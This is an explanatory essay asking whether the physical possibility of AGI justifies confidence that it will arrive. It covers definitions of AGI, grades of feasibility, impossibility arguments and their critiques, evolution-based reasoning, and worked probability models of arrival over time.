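# Does the possibility of AGI in principle justify confidence that it will arrive?

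## What exactly does the argument from possibility claim?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do essentially all the cognitive work people can do, at least as well as they do it. Researchers, investors and governments disagree about whether and when anyone will build such a system. People who are confident that someone will often argue that human brains are physical objects that produce general intelligence, so the laws of physics allow people to build a machine that does the same. They add that companies are spending vast sums on building one, and conclude from these two points that someone will build it.

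Critics answer that other technologies were also possible and also well funded, and disappointed all the same. Their favourite example is virtual reality.

As strict logic, the argument works only if people succeed at every well-funded project that is physically possible, and a single failure is enough to disprove that assumption. The argument makes better sense as a claim that possibility and money together make AGI likely to arrive. How likely depends on what "AGI", "possible" and "will" mean, and people on both sides use all three words loosely.

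### What counts as AGI

The definition above is close to one from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, quoted in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026): a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses a different definition in its Charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". As Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out, a system qualifies only if it is capable across many kinds of work and does that work without a person directing every step.

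*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from a leading psychological model of human cognition, weighted each at 10%, and adapted the tests psychologists use on people. A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, but both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retain what is learned. The score covers core mental abilities, not specialised professional know-how, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it does not directly predict automation. A system could in theory score 100% and still not meet OpenAI's definition.

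ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs puzzle-like tests for AI systems, instead defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

These differences mattered in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. According to Business Standard, OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. Astra solved nearly all of ARC Prize's newest test in one of two set-ups, but the foundation declined to call it AGI because the test's environments are closed and rule-bound, unlike the open-ended real world.

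Others think AGI arrived some time ago. Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that existing systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards", as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* They weigh evidence in three tiers, which Johnson describes in an article for the University of California: adequate conversation, expert performance such as olympiad gold medals, and revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They argue that the leading language models already meet the first two, and that general intelligence cannot require the third because few humans ever make such a breakthrough. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford had already claimed in a 2023 essay that AGI was here, according to Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, because language models could do things that nobody had directly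 trained them to do. But Joscha Bach, a longtime AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need the whole internet to learn.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test one strong claim against five families of definition. The claim is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported it. Those based on levels of capability, psychological profile or learning efficiency did not, and economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exact tally deserves little weight, but the overall result fits what happened with Astra.

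The definition of AGI affects both the premise and the conclusion of the argument from possibility. Under a loose definition like Chen's, the conclusion is already true, but much less dramatic than the one most people have in mind. Under a very demanding definition, even the premise that physics allows AGI becomes doubtful. *AI Must Embrace Specialization* argues that no system with finite resources could meet a well-known definition from Google DeepMind, which combines broad generality with performance at or above human level. The human brain is evidence only that human-level intelligence is possible, so someone who argues from the brain has to use a human-level definition throughout the argument.

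### Four grades of possibility

"Possible" covers at least four different claims. A trip from London to New York shows how far apart they are.

A non-stop flight that stops in Iceland is logically impossible because the description contradicts itself, and no future discovery could change that. A flight that takes a hundredth of a second involves no contradiction, but it is physically impossible because even light takes almost twice that long to cover the distance. A ten-minute flight is physically possible, since it breaks no law of physics, but it is not technically feasible. No aircraft or rocket that engineers know how to build, or could build with modest improvements, would get passengers there alive in that time.

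A flight of three and a half hours is technically feasible, because Concorde made it routinely until 2003. Its operators retired the plane when ticket sales no longer justified the upkeep, so the trip failed on economic grounds. Airlines sell the ordinary flight of seven or eight hours every day, so it passes on all four counts.

Something is possible in principle if neither logic nor the laws of physics forbid it, whether or not anyone knows how to do it. It is technically feasible if known methods, or modest extensions of them, would achieve it at a cost someone could pay. It is economically possible if someone also finds it worth that cost. Each grade of possibility presupposes the ones before it but does not imply the ones after it. For example, the ten-minute flight between London and New York has always been possible in principle, but that has not brought it any closer to happening.

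The observation that brains are physical supports the claim that AGI is physically possible. But most of the current dispute about AGI is about technical feasibility, in particular whether today's methods, or modest extensions of them, are enough to build it.

### Feasibility as a chance of success

Political philosophers have dealt with a similar confusion. People often dismiss a proposed reform as infeasible, but it is not obvious what they mean. Lawford-Smith (2011) observed that if "feasible" meant only conceptually or metaphysically possible, almost every proposal would qualify, including those of anarchists, communists and designers of utopias. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith offered a stricter definition, in which a feasible state of affairs is roughly one that "we could actually bring about".

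Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, turned this into a statement about probability, in two versions. In the yes-or-no version, an outcome is feasible if some person or organised group has an available action that gives the outcome a probability above zero. In the graded version, the feasibility of an outcome is a number:

feasibility of outcome O = P(O | the best available action)

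The vertical bar means "given that". Her example is a vineyard whose grapes must be picked before they rot. A fruit-pickers' union with nothing else to do would almost certainly manage it. A single picker would almost certainly fail, though a cautious observer might not put the picker's chance at exactly zero. If that chance is above zero, the yes-or-no version calls the harvest feasible for both, and only the graded version separates them. Some philosophers add a cut-off and call an outcome feasible when it has what Chahboun, in *The reasonability threshold in feasibility as 'conditional probability'*, calls a "reasonable probability of success".

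Whether AGI is possible in principle is a yes-or-no question. If the answer is yes, that removes one reason for setting the probability of AGI at zero, but leaves open whether the right figure is 2% or 98%.

The graded version also clarifies what the premise about money contributes. Lawford-Smith assumes that the agent tries, so that people cannot escape an obligation merely by being unwilling to meet it. Critics object that this hides real obstacles, since some things prevent success by preventing the attempt. A forecaster cannot assume the attempt and has to ask whether anyone will make it. For AGI, the spending largely settles that question, because it shows that people are trying. But the formula refers to the best available action, and the money may be going into a different one. If current methods are a dead end and a neglected approach would have worked, AGI could be quite feasible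 in Lawford-Smith's sense even though the actual effort had a poor chance of success.

### "Ever" and "by a given date"

A claim of feasibility also needs a time limit. The grapes have to be harvested before they go bad. Lawford-Smith gives another example of a person who speaks no Portuguese today but can enrol in a class and learn it later. Whether speaking Portuguese is feasible for her depends on the deadline.

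She separates limits that always hold, such as those of logic and the laws of nature, from limits that hold only for now, such as a budget or the size of a workforce. The premise that brains are physical concerns the first kind. It was as true in 1900 as it is today, so it gives no reason to expect AGI in 2035 rather than 2135. Any date in the conclusion needs support from another premise.

If AGI arrives by 2040, then it arrives at some point, but it could also arrive later. The probability that it arrives by a given date therefore cannot be higher than the probability that it ever arrives, and may be far lower. At the end of 2040, people who have agreed on a definition of AGI will know whether it arrived by then, but no amount of waiting can refute the claim that it will arrive eventually. An investor with a ten-year fund or a government planning its schools needs to know whether AGI will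 arrive by a particular date, so a good argument that it will arrive eventually may be of little use to either.

Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys whose median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers is 2047. The surveys reach even odds of the full automation of labour only in 2116, 69 years later, although the two outcomes sound nearly identical. The surveys predate the systems of 2026, so the dates may be out of date, but such a wide gap suggests that many forecasts of "AGI" depend heavily on the wording of the question.

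### Four links between possibility and arrival

With a definition and a date in place, the conclusion breaks into four links, all of which have to hold:

- AGI is physically possible.
- Someone finds a method for building it by the date.
- The method is affordable.
- People go ahead and build it, and nobody stops them.

The last link is not guaranteed. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that safety concerns led OpenAI to abandon the planned rollout of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and that AI executives have jointly called for a slowdown in research. The cancellation shows that a company may hold back a system it has already built, though this is a much smaller step than giving up on AGI.

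Suppose the date is 2040, and suppose someone gives the four links probabilities of 95%, 60%, 80% and 85%. These numbers are pure invention and serve only to show the arithmetic. Each is the probability of that link given that the links before it hold, so the probability of arrival is their product:

0.95 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.85 ≈ 0.39

That is 39%. The table shows the result if one link were certain, given that the links before it hold, with the other three figures unchanged.

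| Link | Invented probability | Chance of arrival by 2040 if this link were certain |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is physically possible | 95% | 41% |
| Someone finds a method by 2040 | 60% | 65% |
| The method is affordable | 80% | 48% |
| People build it and nobody stops them | 85% | 46% |

Proof that AGI is physically possible would raise this forecast from 39% to 41%, because making a link certain divides the product by that link's old probability, here 0.95. News that someone had found a method would raise the forecast to 68%. That is higher than the 65% in the table because a method would also prove that AGI is physically possible. Only the last two links would remain in doubt, and 0.8 × 0.85 is 0.68.

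The proof would matter much more to someone who doubted the physics. A person who suspects that minds are not physical might put the probability that AGI is physically possible at only 30%. With the other numbers unchanged, that person's forecast would start at about 12%, and the proof would raise it to the same 41%. The appeal to physics can therefore be a strong reply to someone who thinks AGI is impossible, but it has almost no force against someone who says that nobody knows how to build it yet, because that person already accepts that it is possible.

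A chain of probabilities like this one can also give an estimate that is too low. The 80% for affordability must be the chance that a method is affordable once someone has found it. Lowering it out of worry that no method will be found counts that worry twice. Carelessly adding links can also make the estimate too low, since ten links at 90% each multiply to only 35%. The link for finding a method covers any method, so doubts about one approach, such as today's language models, lower it only to the extent that the alternatives also look weak.

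Removing the 2040 deadline changes the estimates. With unlimited time, researchers can try more methods, costs can fall, and a ban would have to last forever to prevent AGI. Someone might then keep physical possibility at 95% and give the last three links invented probabilities of 90%, 95% and 90%. The product is about 73%, compared with 39% for arrival by 2040. The same person can hold both estimates without contradiction.

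## Is AGI possible in principle?

The human brain is the main evidence that AGI is possible in principle, because it shows that general intelligence can exist. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared this evidence to the evidence for flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that objects heavier than air could fly long before people built aircraft.

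Nobody built the brain, so the argument needs one more step to show that an artificial system could be intelligent. If the brain's intelligence comes from the arrangement of its matter, then another object with the same arrangement would also be intelligent, and no known law of physics prevents people from assembling one. This conclusion is hard to reject for anyone who accepts that minds depend only on matter. Most of the serious objections concern the further question of whether a computer could have general intelligence.

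### Simulating a brain on a computer

The usual argument that a computer could do what a brain does has three steps:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. Physical laws govern how it changes over time.
3. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system.

The claim about universal computers is the most ambitious of these. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proposed that an idealised computer, the Turing machine, can compute anything that a person could work out by following a mechanical procedure. Their thesis is about mathematics and doesn't settle whether a computer can reproduce a physical system such as a brain. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch extended it to physics. According to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Deutsch showed that a Turing machine cannot simulate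 quantum systems in his strict sense, so he described a universal quantum computer that can.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, set out this argument in order to attack it. They point out that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, which nobody has proved. They also describe what a simulation would require. In quantum mechanics, an isolated system changes over a time t according to

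U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ)

where ħ is a constant of nature and H, the Hamiltonian, describes the system's energy. Anyone who knows H and the system's starting state can in principle calculate its state at any later time. For a brain, that means knowing the state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody can measure all this.

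The missing measurements make such a simulation technically infeasible, but not impossible in principle. A more important limitation is that Deutsch's principle is unproven. If it is wrong about brains, a computer might be unable to do what a brain does. The existence proof would still hold, because it does not depend on computers.

### Chalmers's arguments from emulation and evolution

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) went further and used the brain to argue that, "absent defeaters", human-level AI will arrive "before long", by which he meant within centuries. He counted a system as human-level if it is at least as intelligent as an average person, which is a lower bar than AGI.

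One of his arguments is that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that an emulation would be a human-level AI. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly the same behaviour.

Several philosophers and scientists had already denied parts of this argument. John Lucas and Roger Penrose argued that human thought goes beyond anything a computer can do, and Hubert Dreyfus denied that the brain works by following symbolic rules. Chalmers replied that an AI need not be a conventional computer. If the brain relies on unusual quantum processes, as Penrose thinks, engineers could try to build a machine that uses them too. John Searle and Ned Block objected that an emulation might behave intelligently without having a mind. Chalmers set this aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since machines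 that acted with superhuman intelligence would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. He saw little evidence for the remaining objection, that a non-physical mind steers the brain, but did not consider the matter entirely settled.

The premise that people *will* be able to emulate the brain is harder to defend. Chalmers offered two reasons for it. The first is that a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes, but this shows only that emulation is possible in principle. The second is that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no limit in sight. This is relevant to whether anyone will succeed, but it is a forecast about scientific progress, and the existence of brains does not support it.

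Chalmers's other argument starts from evolution, which produced human-level intelligence without any intelligence or foresight. People have both, so he reasoned that they should be able to produce it too, and much faster. He acknowledged that someone could resist this by claiming that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complex for anyone to repeat.

In Chalmers's paper, a "defeater" is something that stops people from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban. If researchers never find out how to build AI, that does not count as a defeater, and Chalmers's prediction would be wrong. A critic who heard Chalmers speak, writing on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009), misread "absent defeaters" as "absent anything that may get in the way". That reading makes the prediction almost empty, because anything will arrive if nothing gets in its way.

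The proviso still weakens the prediction considerably. As Prinz (2013) observed in a commentary, how likely the outcome is depends on how likely the defeaters are. Chalmers also conceded that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that people never had the ability. If AGI were possible but needed more resources than people had, his prediction might therefore technically hold even though AGI never arrived.

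### Landgrebe and Smith's case for impossibility

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that AGI is impossible, even though they agree that the brain is entirely physical. They reason that computers run mathematical models, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of the brain because it is a complex system. By this they mean, among other things, that its parts keep evolving and affecting one another, its behaviour depends on context, and it never settles into equilibrium.

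Landgrebe and Smith's argument relies on such systems being non-ergodic. A process is ergodic if following a single case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once. They illustrate non-ergodicity with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. These average 1.05, so average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about half the time, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 over two rounds, which is a loss of about 5% a round.

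The gap soon becomes enormous. For a player who starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds, the average over every possible sequence of wins and losses is about $13,000, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses ends up with about 50 cents. A small number of extremely lucky sequences pull up the average, so it is almost useless for predicting an individual player's result.

Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. A learning system's good results on its training examples carry over to new cases only if those cases come from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of situations with the same patterns. Human beings and their surroundings keep generating situations unlike earlier ones, so Landgrebe and Smith conclude that past data can never be an adequate sample of what a machine will face.

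Non-ergodicity alone is not enough to support this conclusion. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith accept this, and reply that real complex systems lack the regular patterns that make the gamble easy to describe. But a system with no guarantee of success in new situations may still succeed. People also learn from a limited past and have no such guarantee. Landgrebe and Smith believe the human brain can respond well to new situations without preparation, and call this ability intelligence. If they are right, a physical system already has this ability, and nobody had to give it a mathematical model of the world. They do not convincingly explain why people could never build another system with it.

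#### Does AGI need a model of the brain?

*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2024) quotes the book as claiming that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software. Today's language models are an obvious challenge to this claim. Engineers made them by adjusting a network's parameters until it became good at predicting text, without writing down equations for a brain.

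Landgrebe and Smith answer that the resulting network is still a mathematical model. They accept the universal approximation theorem, which shows that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. They correctly point out that the theorem applies to a fixed function rather than a changing world, and that it does not guarantee that training will find the right parameters. But the lack of a guarantee does not prove that training cannot work.

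In an earlier paper, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Landgrebe and Smith made claims that are easier to check. They argued that machines could never master human dialogue in its full generality, partly because nobody could collect enough training data, and they expected machines to cope only in highly restricted contexts. Chatbots now converse on almost any subject, so that expectation looks badly wrong, although Landgrebe and Smith can still say that no machine has mastered dialogue in full.

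Landgrebe and Smith predicted in 2026 that machines will be unable to cope with text sequences absent from their training material. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports a case that counts against this. Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős Problem #1196, a 60-year-old mathematical problem. The model found the main step, and leading mathematicians checked it. But mathematics has fixed rules, so success there does not settle how machines will handle the open-ended situations that Landgrebe and Smith have in mind.

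#### "Cannot" and "do not know how"

The computer scientist William Rapaport argues that Landgrebe and Smith confuse what nobody can do now with what nobody could ever do. Nobody currently knows how to model a complex system completely, but it would take a separate argument to show that no mathematics could ever do so. Landgrebe and Smith compare their claim to Turing's result on the halting problem, which proves that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rapaport notes that they offer no comparable proof. They rely partly on the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who doubted that the necessary revolution in mathematics was possible. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either.

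Rapaport also doubts that AGI requires a complete model. Every model leaves things out, and people often act successfully on incomplete knowledge. A balloonist does not need to track each atom of gas in the balloon. Human abilities also vary, so an AGI only has to fall within the human range, not reproduce a particular person. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who claims that a ladder is the only way to reach the moon and then proves that no ladder is long enough.

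This is the more damaging objection because it applies even if Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody will ever have a complete model. They also write that simulating a brain "in principle" is compatible with their view that nobody can obtain the necessary models in practice. So although they call AGI mathematically impossible, they mainly deny that it will ever be technically feasible. If they were right, AGI would never arrive, but the premise that it breaks no law of physics would still stand.

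### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

Another attempted impossibility proof comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Van Rooij and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, claim to prove formally that creating systems with human-like cognition is computationally intractable. Roughly, this means the computation required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer could solve large instances. They conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

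Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out their theorem before criticising it. An imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, which pairs situations with human behaviour. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

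Here s is a situation, Bₛ is the set of acceptable behaviours in that situation, and B is the set of all behaviours. The fraction |Bₛ| / |B| is the success rate of random guessing. If 10 of 1,000 behaviours are acceptable, a random guess succeeds 1% of the time. The program has to beat random guessing by a margin ε(n), which can shrink as the size n of the situations grows, though not too quickly. She does not have to find such a program every time. According to the theorem, this task is intractable, although the standard seems very low.

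The proof connects Dr Ingenia's task to a problem that computer scientists believe is hard. In that problem, each example consists of a string of bits and a one-bit answer. The solver has to decide whether some short program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. If Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method, she could solve this problem efficiently by running the method on the examples and checking whether the resulting program beat chance. So if the problem is as hard as computer scientists believe, no such method can exist.

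Guerzhoy argues that the meaning of D changes partway through. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the informal argument, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw examples. A method might learn well from human behaviour but fail on the artificial examples in the hard problem, and the proof would not apply to it. The theorem does show that no efficient method can learn from *every* such distribution, but computer scientists already knew that.

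He supports this with a test case. If someone replaced "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a collection of photographs, every step of the proof would still hold. The proof would then show that no computer can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, which computers had learned to do by 2012, or even to tell bright images from dark ones.

Human behaviour has a great deal of structure that a learning method can exploit. For example, chess players follow the rules of chess, and people rarely produce ungrammatical strings of words. An account in Neerlandistiek (2024) of one of van Rooij's talks gives the result with an important qualification, that learning is hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers make such assumptions whenever they choose a network's design.

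Repairing the proof would require a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, and then a demonstration that this particular behaviour is hard to learn. One route would be to argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including encryption methods whose output no efficient learner can predict. Guerzhoy doubts this argument because people have small working memories and write down their intermediate steps, which would make learning easier if the data included those steps. He stresses that he has not proved that human behaviour is tractable to learn either, so the question remains open.

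A blog post from the Poggio Lab at MIT offers a limited reason for optimism. It argues that functions a computer can calculate efficiently break down into simple parts, which makes them learnable in principle. But encryption functions are also efficient to calculate, and they are designed to resist learning. The post treats why simple training methods find good solutions as a separate question.

Even a repaired theorem would not rule out building AGI in other ways, such as brain emulation or a system that learns by trial and error, because it concerns only learning to behave like people from examples of their behaviour. An AGI has to do people's cognitive work, but it doesn't have to behave like them to do it. For example, it could do a company's accounts perfectly well without making decisions the way a human accountant does.

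### What evolution shows about difficulty

The evolution of human-level intelligence on Earth shows that such intelligence is possible, but by itself is little evidence of how hard it is to produce. Shulman and Bostrom argue that an observation selection effect undermines the inference that the problem cannot be that hard because a blind process solved it. Suppose intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. If the universe is large enough, some planet will still produce it, and its inhabitants will look back and see that evolution succeeded. They would see the same thing if intelligence evolved on most planets with life.

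How much the effect matters depends on an unresolved dispute about how people should reason from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main positions with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. Someone then learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were picked at random from the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads but only 1% are after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101, or about 99%. The self-indication assumption adds that her existence favours possibilities with more people in them. Before she learns her room number, this makes tails 100 times as likely as heads. Learning the number cancels that advantage, so the probability of heads is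 50%.

Under the self-indication assumption, our existence favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because far more observers like us would exist if it did. The factor in favour is as high as 10¹⁰⁰⁰ in some cases. Almost no evidence from biology could outweigh that, and many people will distrust a principle that settles a question about evolution with so little evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the mere fact that humans evolved favours neither easy nor hard evolution, so we need other evidence to decide between them.

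Some encouraging evidence comes from other animals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately from humans, and crows and elephants also became highly intelligent independently. Our own ancestors had to become intelligent for us to be asking this question, but that selection effect doesn't apply to octopuses. Their abilities therefore suggest that evolving a complex brain from a simple one is not extraordinarily hard. They are weaker evidence about how hard it was to evolve the first nervous system, which all these animals inherited from a common ancestor, or to reach human-level intelligence, which no other living species has done.

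Timing provides a clue about that final stretch. Shulman and Bostrom draw on models by Brandon Carter and Robin Hanson in which evolution has to pass several "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets that pass them all, the steps tend to be spread fairly evenly over the available time, with a similar gap between the last step and the end of habitability. Earth probably has about a billion habitable years left, which suggests only a handful of hard steps. More than one hard step in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees split would also be surprising. But Carter used the late arrival of humans to argue that intelligence is probably rare.

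Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the argument from evolution but does not refute it. They add that even if intelligence evolved fairly easily, it might still be hard to engineer. Expecting engineers to succeed requires optimism about human problem-solving, and the evidence for that must come from outside evolution. Conversely, intelligence that was very hard to evolve could be much easier to engineer, because engineers can study a working brain, whereas evolution worked without one.

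### Method, cost and date

A proof that AGI can exist does not supply a method for building it. Chalmers listed brain emulation, artificial evolution, direct programming and machine learning as possible routes to AI. He doubted that direct programming would succeed but did not choose among the others. In 2010 he thought software was the biggest bottleneck and nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

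It is also unclear how much computation it would take to develop AGI. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence can run on little power once it exists, but finding a design could still require a prohibitive amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom estimated what it would take to re-run the evolution of nervous systems on a computer. Simulating about 10²⁵ neurons through a billion years of evolution within one year would require between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ calculations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10¹⁶. Computers were then becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years or so. At that pace, they would need about a century to reach the low estimate and nearly two centuries to reach the high one. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵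 or 10²⁵.

We also cannot infer from the brain when AGI will arrive, as the predictions that Chalmers collected show. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that machines would begin a runaway increase in intelligence by 2021, and in 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers himself said he would be surprised to see it before about 2040, but gave it a somewhat better than even chance of arriving before 2100. None of them doubted that it was possible, but their dates differed because Yudkowsky extrapolated from the speed of computer hardware, Kurzweil from the prospects for emulating a whole brain, and Chalmers from the long record of disappointments in AI research.

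## If AGI is possible, must it be built eventually?

People who are convinced that AGI is possible often add that someone is bound to build it eventually. They may admit that nobody knows the method, the cost or the date, but they expect centuries of research to resolve all three. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist David Deutsch have each proposed a general principle about technology that supports this expectation.

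### Bostrom's technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, which holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will eventually acquire "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He counted a technology as possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

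Bostrom finds this plausible because neglected projects tend to get easier as instruments and scientific understanding improve, until even a technology that nobody prioritised can be developed with a tiny effort. Researchers may also reach the same capability by an indirect route. On this view, funding decisions affect when people gain a capability, but not whether they ever do.

The conjecture concerns capabilities, not particular machines. If a collection of specialised AI systems gave people everything they wanted from AGI, the conjecture could hold even if nobody ever built a single general system. It is also limited to important and basic capabilities. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* leaves out this limit, so its version covers every capability that physics allows, which is much harder to believe. Physics probably allows a working clock the size of a mountain range,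 but people may never want one enough to build it.

Bostrom described two ways his conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too hard to develop, however long people work on it. This is roughly what Landgrebe and Smith believe about AGI. Or a capability might depend on one particular technology that people could develop but never do, even though research in general continues. The conjecture applies only if research continues, and research could end because humanity goes extinct or for some other reason.

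Bostrom did not prove the conjecture. But in a shorter essay with the same title, he asked people who doubt that radical technologies will arrive whether they doubt that the technology is feasible at all, or only that it will come soon. Someone who says "never" has to explain why fifty, two hundred or even ten thousand years would not be enough. The question is just as useful for believers, because someone whose confidence depends on having ten thousand years has not given a reason to expect AGI within fifty.

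### Deutsch's certainty about possibility and doubts about timing

Deutsch's principle is even broader. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argued that people can achieve anything the laws of physics do not forbid, given the right knowledge. If people could never make some change to the physical world, no matter what they knew, that would be a regularity in nature, and Deutsch holds that every regularity has an explanation. The explanation would be a law of nature or a consequence of one, so the laws of physics would forbid the change.

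Even if this argument works, it doesn't show that anyone will acquire the right knowledge. For example, anyone who knows a safe's random 100-digit code can open it in a minute, so opening it is achievable in Deutsch's sense. But someone without the code who tried a billion combinations a second would need more than 10⁸⁰ years to try them all. Scientists don't search this blindly, and Deutsch has a detailed theory of how they make progress by proposing and criticising explanations. But his principle doesn't guarantee that they will find any particular piece of knowledge, let alone by a certain date.

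Deutsch argued in his essay "Creative Blocks" (abridged version, Oxford Martin School, 2012) that AGI "must be possible" because of his principle about universal computers. He also wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, and that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming an AGI than Alan Turing would have been. Turing had expected people to speak routinely of thinking machines by 2000.

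Deutsch blamed this failure on philosophy. He thought that people differ from all other known objects because they can create new explanations, and that nobody can program this ability without first understanding it. He still thought that a single idea might be all that was missing, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever". His reason was that humans have the ability and apes do not, so the information needed to produce it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA.

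*Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of a talk Deutsch gave in Cambridge, reports his view that AGI is "inevitable but very hard" and shows no sign of being imminent. He therefore accepts that AGI is possible and will eventually arrive, but rejects the conclusion that it is close.

Deutsch's claim that the field had made no progress was disputed from the start. The LessWrong post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* objected that probabilistic graphical models, which represent how uncertain facts depend on one another, were an important advance. The essay also predates today's language models. But according to the summary of his talk, Deutsch holds that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. On that view, almost nothing short of an AGI could prove him wrong, which makes his pessimism about timing hard to test. His position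 is coherent, though, and it shows that someone can be completely certain AGI is possible and still expect a long wait.

### Does a chance every year add up to certainty?

Whether a project with some chance of success every year must eventually succeed depends on how that chance changes over time.

The yearly chance of success is the probability that someone achieves a technology in a given year if nobody has achieved it before. If this chance stays at a constant value p, the probability of success within n years is

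1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance of success is 1% each year, the probability of success within a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Within 500 years it is more than 99%, and it approaches 100% if people keep trying.

Now suppose that the chance starts at 1% but shrinks by 3% a year, so that it is 0.97% in the second year and about 0.94% in the third. The probability of never succeeding is

(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.0097) × (1 − 0.009409) × … ≈ 0.72

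Suppose the chance of building AGI is 1% in the first year and, as long as no one has succeeded, shrinks by 3% of its value each year. Even over an endless series of years, these chances add up to only 0.01/0.03, or one third. When the yearly chances are small, the probability of permanent failure is roughly e raised to minus their sum, and e^(−1/3) is about 0.72. The probability that anyone ever builds AGI is therefore only about 28%, although success remains possible every year.

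| Yearly chance of success | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 39% | 63% | Approaches 100% |
| Starts at 1% and shrinks by 3% a year | 23% | 27% | 28% |
| Starts at 1% and grows by 3% a year | 68% | 99.8% | 100% |

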